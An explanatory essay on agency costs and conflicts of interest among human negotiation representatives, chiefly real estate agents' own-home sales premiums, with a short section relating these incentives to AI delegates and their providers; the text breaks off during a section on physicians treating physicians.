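# Conflicts of interest in human negotiation representatives, and what they teach about AI delegates

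## What is an agency cost, and why hire someone to negotiate?

A negotiation representative bargains on behalf of another person, called the principal or client. Real estate agents do this for home buyers and sellers, lawyers for people in a dispute, mortgage brokers for borrowers, and sports agents for athletes. In *Negotiating on Behalf of Others*, Mnookin and Susskind (1999) thought most bargaining theory was wrong to start with two principals who deal with each other directly, because most people who negotiate, including diplomats and salespeople, do so for somebody else.

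Representatives have their own interests, which can conflict with the client's. A real estate agent may prefer a quick sale to a slower one on better terms. A lawyer who bills by the hour loses nothing when a case drags on. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and lawmakers and professional bodies have tried to limit them with rules about fees, licences, disclosure and loyalty. The same problem now arises with software, since companies have begun to offer AI systems that search, haggle and pay on their users' behalf.

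Economists and lawyers usually call a person who acts for a principal an "agent". That word is also used in several job titles and, more recently, for a type of AI system, so "representative" is less likely to mislead.

### Reasons to hire a representative

Most of the reasons to hire a negotiator are practical. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard advises people to send someone else when they do not know the subject or the rules, when time or distance keeps them from negotiating properly, or when they get on badly with the other side.

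Clients would probably give expertise as their first reason for hiring a representative. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic analysis of AI agents, contrasts a family that may buy a home once in ten years with a real estate agent who deals in homes every day. Similarly, a writer in California who has never dealt with publishers will probably do better with a literary agent in New York. Even a client who could do the work herself may find that a representative's time costs less than her own. A company and a workforce with years of rancour behind them may get further if experienced outsiders, who have more emotional distance, do the talking. Shahidi and colleagues add that a representative can conceal the client's identity. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously because sellers who knew the buyer could have raised their prices.

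A less obvious reason to hire a negotiator is commitment, because a representative who has no power to concede can credibly hold firm. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows both facts, the buyer's refusal to go above $16,000 is not very convincing, because the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. Now suppose that the buyer is a representative whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

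The tactic works only if the instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are. A limit that the principal can lift with a phone call does not bind anyone, and a secret limit only makes a failed deal more likely. The seller may also have already committed to a price, say $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Schelling considered this risk of stalemate a standing feature of such tactics.

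Limited authority can also protect the client from the representative. The Program on Negotiation's *Business Negotiation Techniques and Dealmaking* recommends letting a representative explore a broad range of terms while the client keeps the power to make final commitments. That is sensible advice, but it is in tension with Schelling's, because if the representative can call the client to approve a good deal, the client can also approve a bad one, and the other side will know it.

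Schelling also saw that a representative can make a threat or promise believable by having different incentives from the client. In his example, a private driver who threatens to sue after a car accident is not very convincing, because a lawsuit may not be worth the trouble to him. An insurance company's threat is more credible, because the company has to consider its reputation in future accidents.

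Gilson and Mnookin argue in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that hiring lawyers can also help two parties cooperate. In their model, two people dispute the division of $100, and each can either disclose all the relevant information or hide what is unfavourable. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, each spends $15 uncovering what the other hid and ends with $35. If only one hides, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each person does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so both hide and each ends up $15 poorer than if both had disclosed. Lawyers meet the same opponents in case after case, so they can build a reputation for openness that a one-time litigant cannot. If both parties choose lawyers with that reputation, each has some reason to trust the other's disclosures.

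A gap between the representative's interests and the client's can therefore help the client. The cooperative lawyer is useful because she has something to protect that her client does not. But Gilson and Mnookin recognise that two lawyers who both profit from a long fight may keep it going at their clients' expense. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a theoretical paper, considers both the benefit and the danger. In its model, a seller writes a contract that must both motivate an intermediary and gain an advantage over the buyer.

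### The three parts of an agency cost

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the standard definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which one person, the principal, engages another to perform a service and hands over some power to decide. If both people look after their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the representative will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling wrote mainly about shareholders and managers, but they said the same problem occurs in the real estate market and the performing arts.

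Agency costs are then the sum of three amounts:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the representative. A home seller might ask for a log of viewings or pay for a second valuation. Jensen and Meckling also count operating rules, budget limits and pay schemes here.
- Bonding costs are what the representative spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure that the client receives compensation if it fails.
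- The residual loss is what the principal still loses, after all this, because the representative's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

This definition compares a real representative with one who decides perfectly for the client and whom nobody needs to watch. Jensen and Meckling thought this ideal was generally impossible to achieve at zero cost, and they observed that some agency cost arises in any joint effort, including writing their own paper. So a positive agency cost does not show that the client was wrong to hire someone. A seller might lose $3,000 to her agent's haste and still end up with $10,000 more than the price she would have got alone.

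An agency cost can remain even when everyone has taken sensible precautions. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) restates the definition to include the value lost because fully enforcing the contract would cost more than it saves. A client who checked every telephone call could keep her representative obedient, but she would do about as much work as if she had made the calls herself. In practice, the client has to judge how large the loss is and whether a given remedy would cost less than it recovers.

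### Hidden action and hidden information

Clients are at a disadvantage in two different ways, which *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) named hidden action and hidden information.

Hidden action is typically effort. The client cannot see how many buyers the real estate agent telephoned or how carefully the lawyer read the file. This would not matter if she could infer effort exactly from the result, but the price of a house also depends on the season, the neighbours and luck. An agent may work hard and get a poor price, or do little and get a good one, so the client cannot judge the agent's effort from one sale.

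With hidden information, the client may see exactly what the representative does and still not know whether it was right. Suppose an agent advises a seller to take an offer of $400,000 because the market is softening. Without the agent's knowledge of the market, the seller cannot distinguish an honest judgement from one that happens to suit the agent. Supervising the agent's effort more closely does not help. The representative's information advantage is also a large part of what the client is paying for. Arrow makes the same point about doctors, whose superior knowledge is the basis of the relationship and the reason patients cannot check their diligence.

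Economists often use "moral hazard" for hidden action and "adverse selection" for hidden information. Arrow disliked this usage because both terms come from insurance and strictly apply only to special cases.

One way to deal with hidden action is to let the person who makes the effort keep the proceeds. In Arrow's farming example, a landlord who pays a tenant straight wages gives him little reason to work hard unobserved. A fixed rent gives the tenant a strong reason, because he keeps the whole harvest beyond the rent, but a poor tenant then carries all the risk of bad weather and low prices. Sharecropping, in which landlord and tenant divide the crop, lies in between. Economists call the tenant under a fixed rent the residual claimant, because he gets whatever is left after everyone else has received what they were promised. Fama and Jensen define the term by the risk he bears, since the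 amount left over is uncertain.

In an ordinary home sale with a small commission, the owner is nearly the sole residual claimant, meaning that she keeps almost all of any gain in the sale price and bears almost all of any loss. The real estate agent makes many of the decisions but bears only a small share of the result. When an agent sells her own house, she makes those decisions and bears the result as the owner.

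### How representatives earn their money, and the marginal share

Human representatives work under four basic forms of pay. A representative who earns a percentage of the deal has a reason to close early on worse terms, because extra work for a better result earns them only a fraction of the gain. One who charges by the hour has a reason to make the work last, a familiar complaint about litigators that Gilson and Mnookin examine. One who charges a flat fee has a reason to do only as much work as it takes to earn the fee. One who takes money from a third party has a reason to guide the client towards whatever deal that party rewards.

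A percentage looks like the safest of these, since the client and the representative both gain when the price rises. How much this should reassure the client depends on the marginal share, which is the part the representative keeps of each extra dollar they win for the client.

Suppose a real estate agent earns a 2% commission and pays the costs of selling the house herself. She has an offer of $400,000, which would earn her $8,000. Two more weeks of viewings would raise the price to $405,000 but cost her $300 in time and expenses. Her commission would rise by only $100, leaving her $200 worse off, so if she considers only her own finances, she recommends the current offer. The seller misses out on $4,900, and the two of them together miss out on $4,700.

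To generalize, let *s* be the representative's marginal share, *g* the extra gain and *c* the cost of the effort. Client and representative are jointly better off whenever *g* is greater than *c*, but the representative gains only when *s* × *g* is greater than *c*. With *s* at 0.02, the gain has to be more than fifty times the cost. The agent would have gained from the $300 of viewings only if they had raised the price by more than $15,000.

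The $8,000 gives the agent a strong incentive to complete a sale, but the small share of each extra dollar gives little incentive to improve on an acceptable offer. The client's wishes are an imperfect standard for how much work the agent should do. She keeps 98 cents of each extra dollar and pays nothing for the extra work, so she would want the agent to do $300 of work for a $50 improvement. An agent who declines wastes nothing, because the work would cost more than it gained.

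Under an hourly or flat fee, the marginal share is zero. It can in effect be negative if a third party pays the representative more for deals that are worse for the client. Fees are not the only incentive, however. Arrow noted that doctors' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, though medicine fits the theory almost perfectly in other respects. He thought that professional ethics and reputation provided much of the incentive that his models attributed to money.

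### AI delegates and their providers

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates or transacts for a person within the authority that person has given it. Its power to act separates it from software that only advises. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experimental study of bargaining in groups of three, offers people the same underlying model as an advisor, a coach or a delegate. It compares these roles to the settings of a coding tool that can draw up a plan, ask before each edit, or edit automatically.

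Stern and Greenwood's legal commentary *From Fine Print to Machine Code* uses the term "Transactional Agents" for systems that spend money or enter contracts without human review. Their example is a shopping assistant that compares prices across retailers, reads reviews, confirms that the item is in stock and buys it within the customer's budget.

The provider is the company that builds or operates the delegate. Some providers train their own AI models, and others adapt licensed ones. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish assistants that a user brings to many shops from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform supplies. The provider matters in law because software is not a legal person and cannot be liable. Stern and Greenwood argue that the provider may be the customer's agent in the legal sense, and would then owe the customer a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in the customer's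 interest. A court would consider, among other things, the terms of service and how the customer had set up the system.

Writers on AI compare AI agents with human representatives for several reasons. Shahidi and colleagues hold that people will want AI agents for the same reasons they hire human ones, and expect the systems to catch on first in markets where human agents are already common, such as real estate and job search. Agency law is a framework courts already know. The economic theory of agency focuses on whose interests a representative serves, which is not obvious when a user did not build the system and cannot inspect it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the phrase "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims may shape what such a system does for its user.

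Shahidi and colleagues think some AI agents may be free to the user and funded entirely by advertising. The nearest human parallel is a representative paid by a third party. The software does not benefit from a commission, so the incentives to examine are those of the provider and of whoever pays the provider.

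## Do real estate agents get more for their own homes than for their clients' homes?

When real estate agents sell their own homes, they keep the whole gain from a higher price. Because agents can serve themselves in this way, as few experts can, researchers can make an own-account comparison between the deals agents make for themselves and the deals they make for clients.

The best-known comparison is Levitt and Syverson's *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (2005). In the suburbs of Chicago, agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' similar homes and took 9.5 days longer to sell. The journal version, published in 2008, has the same figures. When later researchers controlled better for the homes' condition, more than half of the premium disappeared.

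### The incentive to sell quickly

A seller's agent keeps less of each extra dollar in the sale price than the commission rate suggests. Levitt and Syverson assume a typical commission of 6% of the sale price. The buyer's agent takes half of this, and the seller's agent gives about half of the remaining 3% to her firm. She therefore keeps about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, yet she pays much of the cost of advertising the home and showing it to buyers.

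Suppose another week of selling costs the agent $200 in time and expenses. If she keeps 1.5% of the sale price, she needs the price to rise by $13,333 ($200 ÷ 0.015) to earn that back. She would be indifferent between selling today and waiting a week for an offer that was certain to be $13,333 higher. The owner of a $300,000 home would much prefer to wait, for a gain of over 4% in a week. Levitt and Syverson compare the agent's contract with sharecropping, which some economists already consider a badly distorted contract. A sharecropper usually keeps half of the crop and deals with the same landlord for many seasons, whereas a home sale is often a one-off.

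A seller who understands her agent's conflict of interest may still follow the agent's advice. Levitt and Syverson explain this with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 theory of biased advice. The agent's interests overlap enough with the seller's that she does better, on average, by listening than by guessing.

But the agent cannot credibly tell the owner how good an offer is. An agent who wants the owner to accept has a reason to call even a barely acceptable offer excellent. The owner knows this, so she learns only whether the agent recommends accepting or rejecting. The agent could back up her praise by offering to pay the owner something extra on acceptance, but the basic model does not allow such payments. The owner ends up accepting some offers that she would have refused if she had known what the agent knew.

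This theory predicts that an agent's own home will sell for more, and take longer to sell, than a client's identical home. Both gaps should be wider where the agent's information advantage is greater.

### The Chicago study

Levitt and Syverson used records from the Multiple Listing Service of Northern Illinois, a database in which agents advertise homes to one another. Each record shows whether the agent has an ownership interest in the home. They studied single-family homes that came onto the market in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002. They dropped any home that sold twice within three years, because somebody may have bought it to renovate and resell. This left about 98,000 sales, including 3,330 in which agents sold their own homes. Agents filled in the records themselves without any independent check, and often left fields blank.

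Agents' homes were not typical. They were larger and newer than other homes on the same block, and more of them had fireplaces and master bathrooms. They sold for $48,445 more than their neighbours on average, but much of that was simply the price of a better house. Levitt and Syverson therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much more an agent-owned home sells for than a client's home with the same recorded features. They added the features in four steps:

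| Features in the model | Extra price for agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb, year and size of the home | 4.8% | 16.9 |
| The above, plus signs of quality such as age, style and fireplaces | 4.2% | 11.0 |
| The above, plus 61 words and phrases from the listing | 3.8% | 10.3 |
| The above, plus the city block | 3.7% | 9.5 |

The last two steps hardly changed the price premium, although controlling for the block made the model much better at predicting prices. Levitt and Syverson took this as a sign that the remaining premium was not due to agents owning better houses.

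On the median home, which sold for $208,000, a 3.7% premium is about $7,700. This fits agents' incentives fairly well. At $200 a week, waiting 9.5 days costs an agent about $270. That is more than the roughly $115 she would earn from an extra $7,700 on a client's home, but much less than the full $7,700 she would get on her own.

Levitt and Syverson also made two stricter estimates. The first compared each agent's own home with homes the same agent sold for clients, which removes any general difference in skill between agents who sold their own homes and agents who did not. The premium fell to 2.9%, and the extra time to 6.5 days. The second assumed that features missing from the data were related to agent ownership in the same way as the recorded ones, which gave a premium of 3.4% and an extra time of 5.7 days. The headline figures are therefore at the upper end of Levitt and Syverson's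 range.

### Where agents know more than their clients

The second prediction was that the premium should be larger when the agent knows much more than the client. Levitt and Syverson tested this by comparing blocks where the houses are similar with blocks where they vary. If all the houses on a street are alike, an owner can learn what hers is worth from the last few sales. This is harder if a Victorian stands next to a ranch house. Agents got 4.3% more for their own homes on the third of blocks with the most varied styles, 3.9% more on the middle third, and 2.3% more on the most uniform third.

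They also compared the premium across periods, because owners gained access to sale prices on the internet during the 1990s. It was 4.9% for homes listed in 1992–1995, 3.2% in 1996–1999 and 2.9% in 2000–2002. The small drop after 1999 is well within the margin of error.

The pattern by type of block is fairly strong evidence that information matters. The pattern over time is weaker evidence, because many other things changed in the housing market over those years. Later data from Phoenix show the opposite trend. The premium, measured without the listing text, rose from 2.5% in 2000–2003 to 4.9% in 2010–2013, even though sellers could find increasing amounts of information online.

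The last test compared buyers who had an agent with buyers who did not. When an agent was selling for a client, both groups paid practically the same price. When she was selling her own home, her premium was 3.3% if the buyer had an agent and 5.2% if the buyer did not.

Levitt and Syverson suggest that buyers without an agent know less about prices and will pay more if pressed. An agent selling a client's home has little reason to press them, because she keeps the whole commission when the buyer has no agent, so losing that buyer would cost her twice the usual fee. When she sells her own home, the extra commission is small compared with the price, so she bargains hard. Levitt and Syverson say this is only one interpretation, but better houses alone would not easily explain the result, since a nicer kitchen should be worth about as much to a buyer with an agent as to one without.

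### Why the extra days matter

A higher price alone would not show that agents give their clients bad advice. Agents might own homes that are better in ways the data do not record, such as tasteful decoration or careful maintenance, or they might work harder when the home is theirs. Levitt and Syverson argue that the extra 9.5 days on the market are evidence against both explanations, because a more attractive home or a harder-working agent should lead to a faster sale. They found a higher price and a slower sale, which is what one would expect if agents hold out for better offers on their own homes and tell clients to accept earlier ones.

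A third possibility is that agents are more patient than their clients, so they wait longer and get more. But a 3.7% gain for 9.5 days of waiting equals an annual interest rate of about 140%, and clients would have to be extraordinarily impatient to turn that down knowingly. Levitt and Syverson also doubt that agents are more willing to take risks than other sellers, because a fall in house prices would reduce both an agent's income and the value of her home.

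Levitt and Syverson's own results weaken the argument about hidden quality, because some of the features that raised prices also slowed sales. Homes whose listings mentioned granite sold for about 9% more than otherwise similar homes and took 12 days longer. A fourth bedroom added about 6% to the price and 11 days to the wait. Other signs of quality went with faster sales; homes described as "immaculate", for example, sold about 13 days sooner. Perhaps expensive features appeal to fewer buyers than good upkeep does. These results mean that hidden quality could have made agents' homes slower to sell, particularly as agents were more likely than their neighbours to have granite.

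Effort is also hard to rule out completely as an explanation. An agent who works harder on her own home may attract more offers and then wait for a better one. Levitt and Syverson accept that extra effort or spending by agents on their own homes would inflate their estimate of the value of the information advantage. They put that value at 3.2% of the price, after allowing for the cost of waiting.

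In some groups, agents' homes did not take significantly longer to sell. In 2000–2002, they took only 2.5 days longer, which was not a statistically significant difference, yet sold for 2.9% more. On the most uniform blocks, the extra five days were not statistically significant either. Both groups show a premium but no clear delay, so the main argument against hidden quality and extra effort as explanations does not apply to them.

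### Texas and Singapore

Researchers have found similar premiums elsewhere. In *Conflicts between principals and agents*, Rutherford, Springer and Yavaş (2005) studied home sales in Texas from 1998 to 2002. According to *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?* (Agarwal, He and colleagues, 2019), they found that agents got about 4.5% more for their own houses than for their clients' houses. But the agents did not take longer to sell their own houses, so the Texas results match Levitt and Syverson's on price but not on time.

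Rutherford published a separate study of the condominium market in 2007. Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, quote a premium of 3.0% to 7.0% for agents who sold their own condominiums. These agents did wait longer to sell, as in Chicago.

Agarwal and colleagues studied agents as buyers by matching more than 100,000 sales of private apartments and condominiums in Singapore, from 1995 to 2012, with the official register of real estate agents. Agents who bought homes for themselves paid 2.54% less than other buyers paid for comparable homes. The discount was larger where information about the market was scarcer.

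Agarwal and colleagues also had listing data, so they could estimate where the discount came from. About a fifth came from which homes agents chose. Agents see many homes at work, and they picked ones with asking prices about 0.5% lower than those other buyers picked. About 70% came from bargaining, with agents getting the asking price down by 1.8% more than other buyers. They seem to have used what they knew about the seller's situation. They got discounts from bankrupt sellers only after the bankruptcy appeared in court records, and none from investors, who presumably knew the market as well as they did. Agarwal and colleagues also mention a 2016 study of Miami by Allen and co-authors, in which agents paid 4% less than other buyers.

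These large savings confirm that agents know things that ordinary buyers and sellers do not, but they are weaker evidence about loyalty. Buyers in Singapore do not usually pay an agent, so the study mostly compares experts with amateurs acting for themselves. An agent who gets a bargain from a bankrupt seller is not being disloyal if that seller was never a client.

### The challenge from the listing text

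*Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) makes the strongest case against these premiums. It argues that earlier researchers credited agents for higher prices that came from features any buyer could see in the agents' homes but the statistical models left out.

One example is a pair of homes in the same Phoenix neighbourhood, each with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and about 1,480 square feet. They sold within two weeks of each other in October 2002, the first for $124,000 and the second for $88,000. According to the listings, the first had a custom kitchen and a "beautiful in ground pool & spa", while the second needed cosmetic repairs and a newly plastered pool, which explains the price difference. A model that used only the standard features predicted a price about 15% too low for the first home and, relative to the prediction, 16% too high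 for the second. Adding the listing text to the model reduced the errors to about 1% and 4%.

An omission like this creates a false premium if the missing features are more common in agents' homes. Suppose that new carpets and paint add 2% to a home's price, and that half of agents' homes have them but only a tenth of clients' homes do. A model that ignores carpets and paint will show a premium of 0.8% for agents (2% × 0.4), even if agents and clients get the same price for the same home.

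Levitt and Syverson had worried about this too, so they included their 61 words and phrases. But they chose the list by hand, and it contained vague praise such as "fantastic" and "charming". Liu and colleagues started with the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings and selected from them using a form of regression called LASSO. It finds the word values that minimise the model's squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. The penalty pushes the value of most words to exactly zero, so only the useful ones remain.

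They ran this selection twice, first to pick words that predict a home's price and then to pick words that predict whether an agent owns it. They kept every word on either list, about 600 in each city.

The second run is important because agents' homes often had small improvements, such as new paint or a new carpet. Words describing these improvements predicted price too weakly to be kept in the first run, but they were so much more common in agents' listings that leaving them out would still have inflated the estimated premium.

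Liu and colleagues applied the method to about 105,000 sales in Atlanta and 275,000 in Phoenix. The last two rows of the table use only homes that sold more than once and compare each home with itself across sales.

| Model | Atlanta, 2007–2016 | Phoenix, 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features only | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| With Levitt and Syverson's word list | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| With the roughly 600 selected words | 1.5% (not significant) | 1.7% |
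| Repeat sales, no listing text | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Repeat sales, with the selected words | 2.0% (not significant) | 1.3% |

Without the text, they estimated much the same premium as earlier researchers. With it, the premium fell by more than half in both cities. The repeat sales show that comparing a home with itself does not solve the problem, because the home's condition can change between sales. For example, an agent may renovate before selling.

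Liu and colleagues tested whether adding 600 variables would shrink the premium regardless of what the listings said. They shuffled the listings' text so that each home had the text of another home. The premium returned to about its original level, so the content of the listings had reduced it.

They also found that in most periods, agents' homes in Atlanta and Phoenix took no longer to sell than clients' homes, within the margin of error. The exception was the housing bust in Phoenix, when agents' homes took about 10 days longer. Levitt and Syverson's case against hidden quality depended on agents' homes selling more slowly, so this finding weakens their argument nearly as much as the fall in the price premium does.

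### How much of the premium survives

Liu and colleagues concluded in their 2018 draft that agents do not use their information advantage against their clients, and that no agency problem exists. In the abstract of the published 2020 version, they claim somewhat more narrowly that earlier researchers had wrongly blamed asymmetric information for the premium.

The draft's numbers don't support a conclusion as strong as the one it draws. In Phoenix, a premium of 1.7% remained and was clearly different from zero. When Liu and colleagues restricted the comparison to agents who had sold a home of their own, and to neighbourhoods where an agent had done so, a significant premium of 1.0% remained. On the median Phoenix home, which sold for $204,000, these premiums amount to between $2,000 and $3,500.

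The estimated premium in Atlanta was 1.5%, almost the same as in Phoenix, but agents owned only about 2% of the homes in the Atlanta data, compared with 6% in Phoenix, and the estimate was much less precise. Its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 3.5%. The result is therefore not significant, meaning that the data cannot distinguish a moderate premium from none.

Liu and colleagues reply that in simulations their method reliably detected a 1.5% premium in Atlanta. But the standard error in their main results is one percentage point, so a true premium of 1.5% would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. The discrepancy probably arises because the simulations treated the error in each sale as independent, while the main results allow for correlated errors among sales in the same area or by the same agent.

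Controlling for the listing text may also remove part of the difference in how agents treat clients. If an agent's home got a new kitchen years before the sale, the kitchen has nothing to do with how she treats clients, and the model should account for it. But if she repaints her own home before selling because she knows that it pays, and never suggests this to clients, the difference in paint is part of the difference in service, and a model that holds paint constant hides it. The listings do not show which of these happened. Agents do seem to have put similar effort into writing the descriptions, which in Phoenix averaged 437 characters for their own homes and 426 for clients' homes.

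Liu and colleagues did not re-analyse the Chicago sales. Most of those sales were in the 1990s, when agents controlled access to the listings and probably had a bigger information advantage, so the true premium may have been larger in Chicago than in Phoenix. But since Levitt and Syverson's word list removed so little of the premium in Phoenix, it probably did not remove enough in Chicago either.

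The best-supported estimate is therefore a premium of 1% to 2%, with 3.7% as a high estimate for an earlier market. The cause of this smaller premium is less clear than it seemed in 2005. If agents get slightly more for their own homes without waiting longer to sell, then harder work, tougher bargaining or differences in quality not captured in the listings would explain the premium at least as well as bad advice to clients about when to sell.

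### Selling with and without an agent

Comparing agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes measures the service clients get against the best an agent can do. But a client who gets less because her agent rushed the sale may still be better off than if she had sold alone, so a seller deciding whether to hire an agent also needs to know what she would get without one.

The effect of an agent's work on the sale price is difficult to measure because agents usually sell that work, such as advice and negotiation, together with access to the listing database where most buyers look. If homes with agents sell for more, the database may be the reason.

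Bernheim and Meer found a market in which sellers could list a home without hiring an agent. Stanford University owns the land under about 800 homes, which only its faculty and some senior staff may buy. The university's housing office runs a free listing service that nearly every seller uses, with or without an agent. Bernheim and Meer examined 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, including 133 in which the seller had hired an agent.

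Bernheim and Meer found practically no difference in price between homes sold with and without an agent once they accounted for recorded features. The homes that agents handled sold for more, but they were also larger and better. Bernheim and Meer then compared sales of the same home with and without an agent. By this measure, hiring an agent reduced the price of a typical home by 5.9% to 7.7%. The lower price and the commission together cost the owner of an average home nearly $100,000. They also found weaker evidence that sellers with agents set lower initial asking prices and sold sooner, which would fit the incentive that Levitt and Syverson describe.

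If this is right, agents at Stanford cost their clients considerably more than their expertise was worth. But the result comes from a small and unusual market. All the likely buyers worked for one employer and could see every home in one place, so an agent could add little by finding buyers. Bernheim and Meer say their numbers do not carry over directly to the general population.

Changes in a home's condition are also a problem, as they were in the Phoenix repeat sales. If owners tended to hire an agent when their home had become run-down, a low price caused by the home's condition would look like the agent's fault. Bernheim and Meer checked for a similar problem with the sellers, some of whom had sold more than once, and found no evidence that those who hired agents were worse negotiators or had different priorities.

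Agents look less bad in studies of more ordinary markets. Bernheim and Meer cite a large 2009 study by Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné, who compared homes that agents sold through the usual database with homes that owners advertised on a for-sale-by-owner website. The prices were about the same before commission, so owners who sold for themselves were better off by the amount of the commission, although they had to do the work. If the database itself adds value, this result implies that the agents' other services lowered the price somewhat, but the estimate is not precise enough to rule out that they raised it.

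Oddly, so many Stanford sellers hired agents when doing so apparently lost them money. They may have valued the convenience, but Bernheim and Meer doubt that anyone would pay almost $100,000 for it, and suspect that sellers did not know how much agents were costing them. In late 2006, Bernheim and Meer gave an early version of their paper to the housing office, and it circulated among the homeowners. The share of sellers who hired an agent fell from 59.5% in 2006 to 28.6% in 2007.

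## Does comparing agents' own deals with their clients' deals measure disloyalty?

Agents can get more for themselves than for their clients without being disloyal. Several differences add up to this gap, and conflicts of interest cause only some of them. Broxterman and Zhou (2022) observe in *Information Frictions in Real Estate Markets* that most tests of whether local buyers and property professionals earn excess returns have had no basis in economic theory. It therefore helps to identify what could make up the gap before drawing strong conclusions from its size.

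### What the gap contains

Suppose an agent sells her own house for $309,000 and a client's house, with the same recorded features, for $300,000. Her kitchen is newer, which explains $5,000 of the difference. She could wait for a slow buyer while the client had to move for a job, which explains another $1,000. The client refused to repaint the hall, against her advice, and lost $1,500. The agent also talked the client into an early offer and skipped two open houses, which cost the client the remaining $1,500. Only this last amount, a sixth of the gap, comes from the agent's conflict of interest.

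Each part would leave different evidence:

| Part of the gap | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Distorted advice | The agent recommends offers to clients that she would refuse on her own home, and clients who know less about the market lose more |
| Lower effort | The agent puts fewer hours, viewings or advertising dollars into clients' homes, and clients do worse when something else competes for her time |
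| Better or better-kept goods | The gap shrinks once the comparison includes photographs, inspections or written descriptions |
| Different patience or tolerance of risk | Clients with the same savings and deadlines as the agent hold out as long as she does |
| Clients who ignore good advice | Records of the advice show clients overruling it, and the gap disappears among those who follow it |

Sale records contain almost none of this, so researchers have relied heavily on how long homes take to sell. Selling time is hard to interpret, because distorted advice shortens it and low effort lengthens it. The two effects could cancel out, so the equal selling times in Texas do not rule out either problem.

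Effort and patience also interact, because extra viewings are worth more to an owner who can wait for the offers they bring. There is therefore no unique way to divide the total between effort and patience.

### Landlords and experienced sellers

Rental data can be used to check the results from home sales. Nevada requires agents to disclose in a rental listing whether the landlord has a real estate licence or close ties to someone who does. In more than 270,000 Las Vegas leases from 2009 to 2019, landlords with a licence got 0.7% (about $9 a month) more rent than other landlords. Landlords with close ties to a licensee got 1.1% more, but the difference between the 0.7% and 1.1% figures was not statistically significant. Both figures are based on comparing leases that the same agent arranged, and both are adjusted for the neighbourhood and the recorded features of the home.

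The premium is surprisingly small, given how landlords pay agents. They typically offer a flat commission of about $600, so the agent earns nothing extra from a higher rent, and that alone should make the gap wider than in home sales. But the extra rent adds only about $1,165 to the value of the average property, while agents in the same area get about $3,200 more when they sell their own homes.

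Landlords may be harder to mislead, since they can look up the rents of similar homes. The premium was smaller where more rentals were on offer nearby, and it was more than twice as large when the listing agent had arranged fewer than ten leases. Even a landlord with an agent's licence also has less to gain by holding out for a higher rent. A week's vacancy costs the owner of an average property about $300, and an extra $9 a month takes nearly three years to earn that back.

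The premium for people close to a licensee may reflect loyalty, since an agent's brother need not know anything about property himself and the agent may work harder for him. But the brother may also be readier to take the agent's advice, and the group includes firms and trusts in which the agent could have a stake. Premiums this small could also reflect unrecorded differences in the quality of the properties. Apart from the tax assessor's rating, the only check for renovations was a search of the listings for five words, including "renovated" and "upgrade". This was far cruder than the check that shrank the premium on home sales in Phoenix.

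Bono, Benefield and Allen (2021), in *Do As I Say and As I Do*, tried to determine whether agents do better on their own homes because they shirk when working for clients or because clients ignore their advice. They studied sales of rental homes, whose owners are probably more experienced than the average seller and better able to recognise good advice. If ignored advice is the only cause, these owners should do as well as agents. Bono and colleagues found no difference in price or selling time between the two groups, and suggested that an information gap explained the premiums found in earlier studies better than shirking did.

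The test does not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. An experienced owner recognises good advice, but he also notices when an agent recommends a poor offer or stops returning calls. Agents who shirk whenever they can get away with it would treat him well too, so the result fits both explanations. Agents can also distort their advice only because clients know less than they do. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know what the agents advised.

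### When the agent has a home of her own to sell

Another approach is to compare clients with each other instead of with their agents. In central Virginia between 1999 and 2009, about 11% of clients' homes were on the market at the same time as a home their agent owned. If agents spend time on their own homes that they would otherwise have spent on their clients, these clients should do worse than others.

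In the main estimate, their homes took about 55% longer to sell, or 64 extra days, and sold for 1.3% less, or about $1,800. When the comparison included only closely matched homes, the delay remained, but the price difference was no longer statistically significant.

This design avoids the problem of agents owning nicer homes, since both groups of sellers are clients, but it has a different weakness. A home that stays on the market for ten months is more likely to be there when the agent's own home is also for sale than one that sells in three weeks. Some homes may have been in the conflicted group because they were slow to sell, and matching homes by their features does not correct this. A better comparison would count a client's home as conflicted only if it was already competing with the agent's own on the day it went on sale.

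### Doctors as patients

Doctors have inside knowledge of medicine, but other doctors treat them when they fall ill. Comparing doctors who are patients with other patients therefore shows how much clients' knowledge protects them, not how representatives behave when they act for themselves.

In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) compared mothers who were doctors with other highly educated mothers in California and Texas. Obstetricians who charge for each service usually earn several hundred dollars more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal birth. The doctors were 7% to 9% less likely than the other mothers to have a caesarean, and only about a quarter of the difference came from the hospitals they chose. In Texas, the gap remained when the same obstetrician treated both groups.

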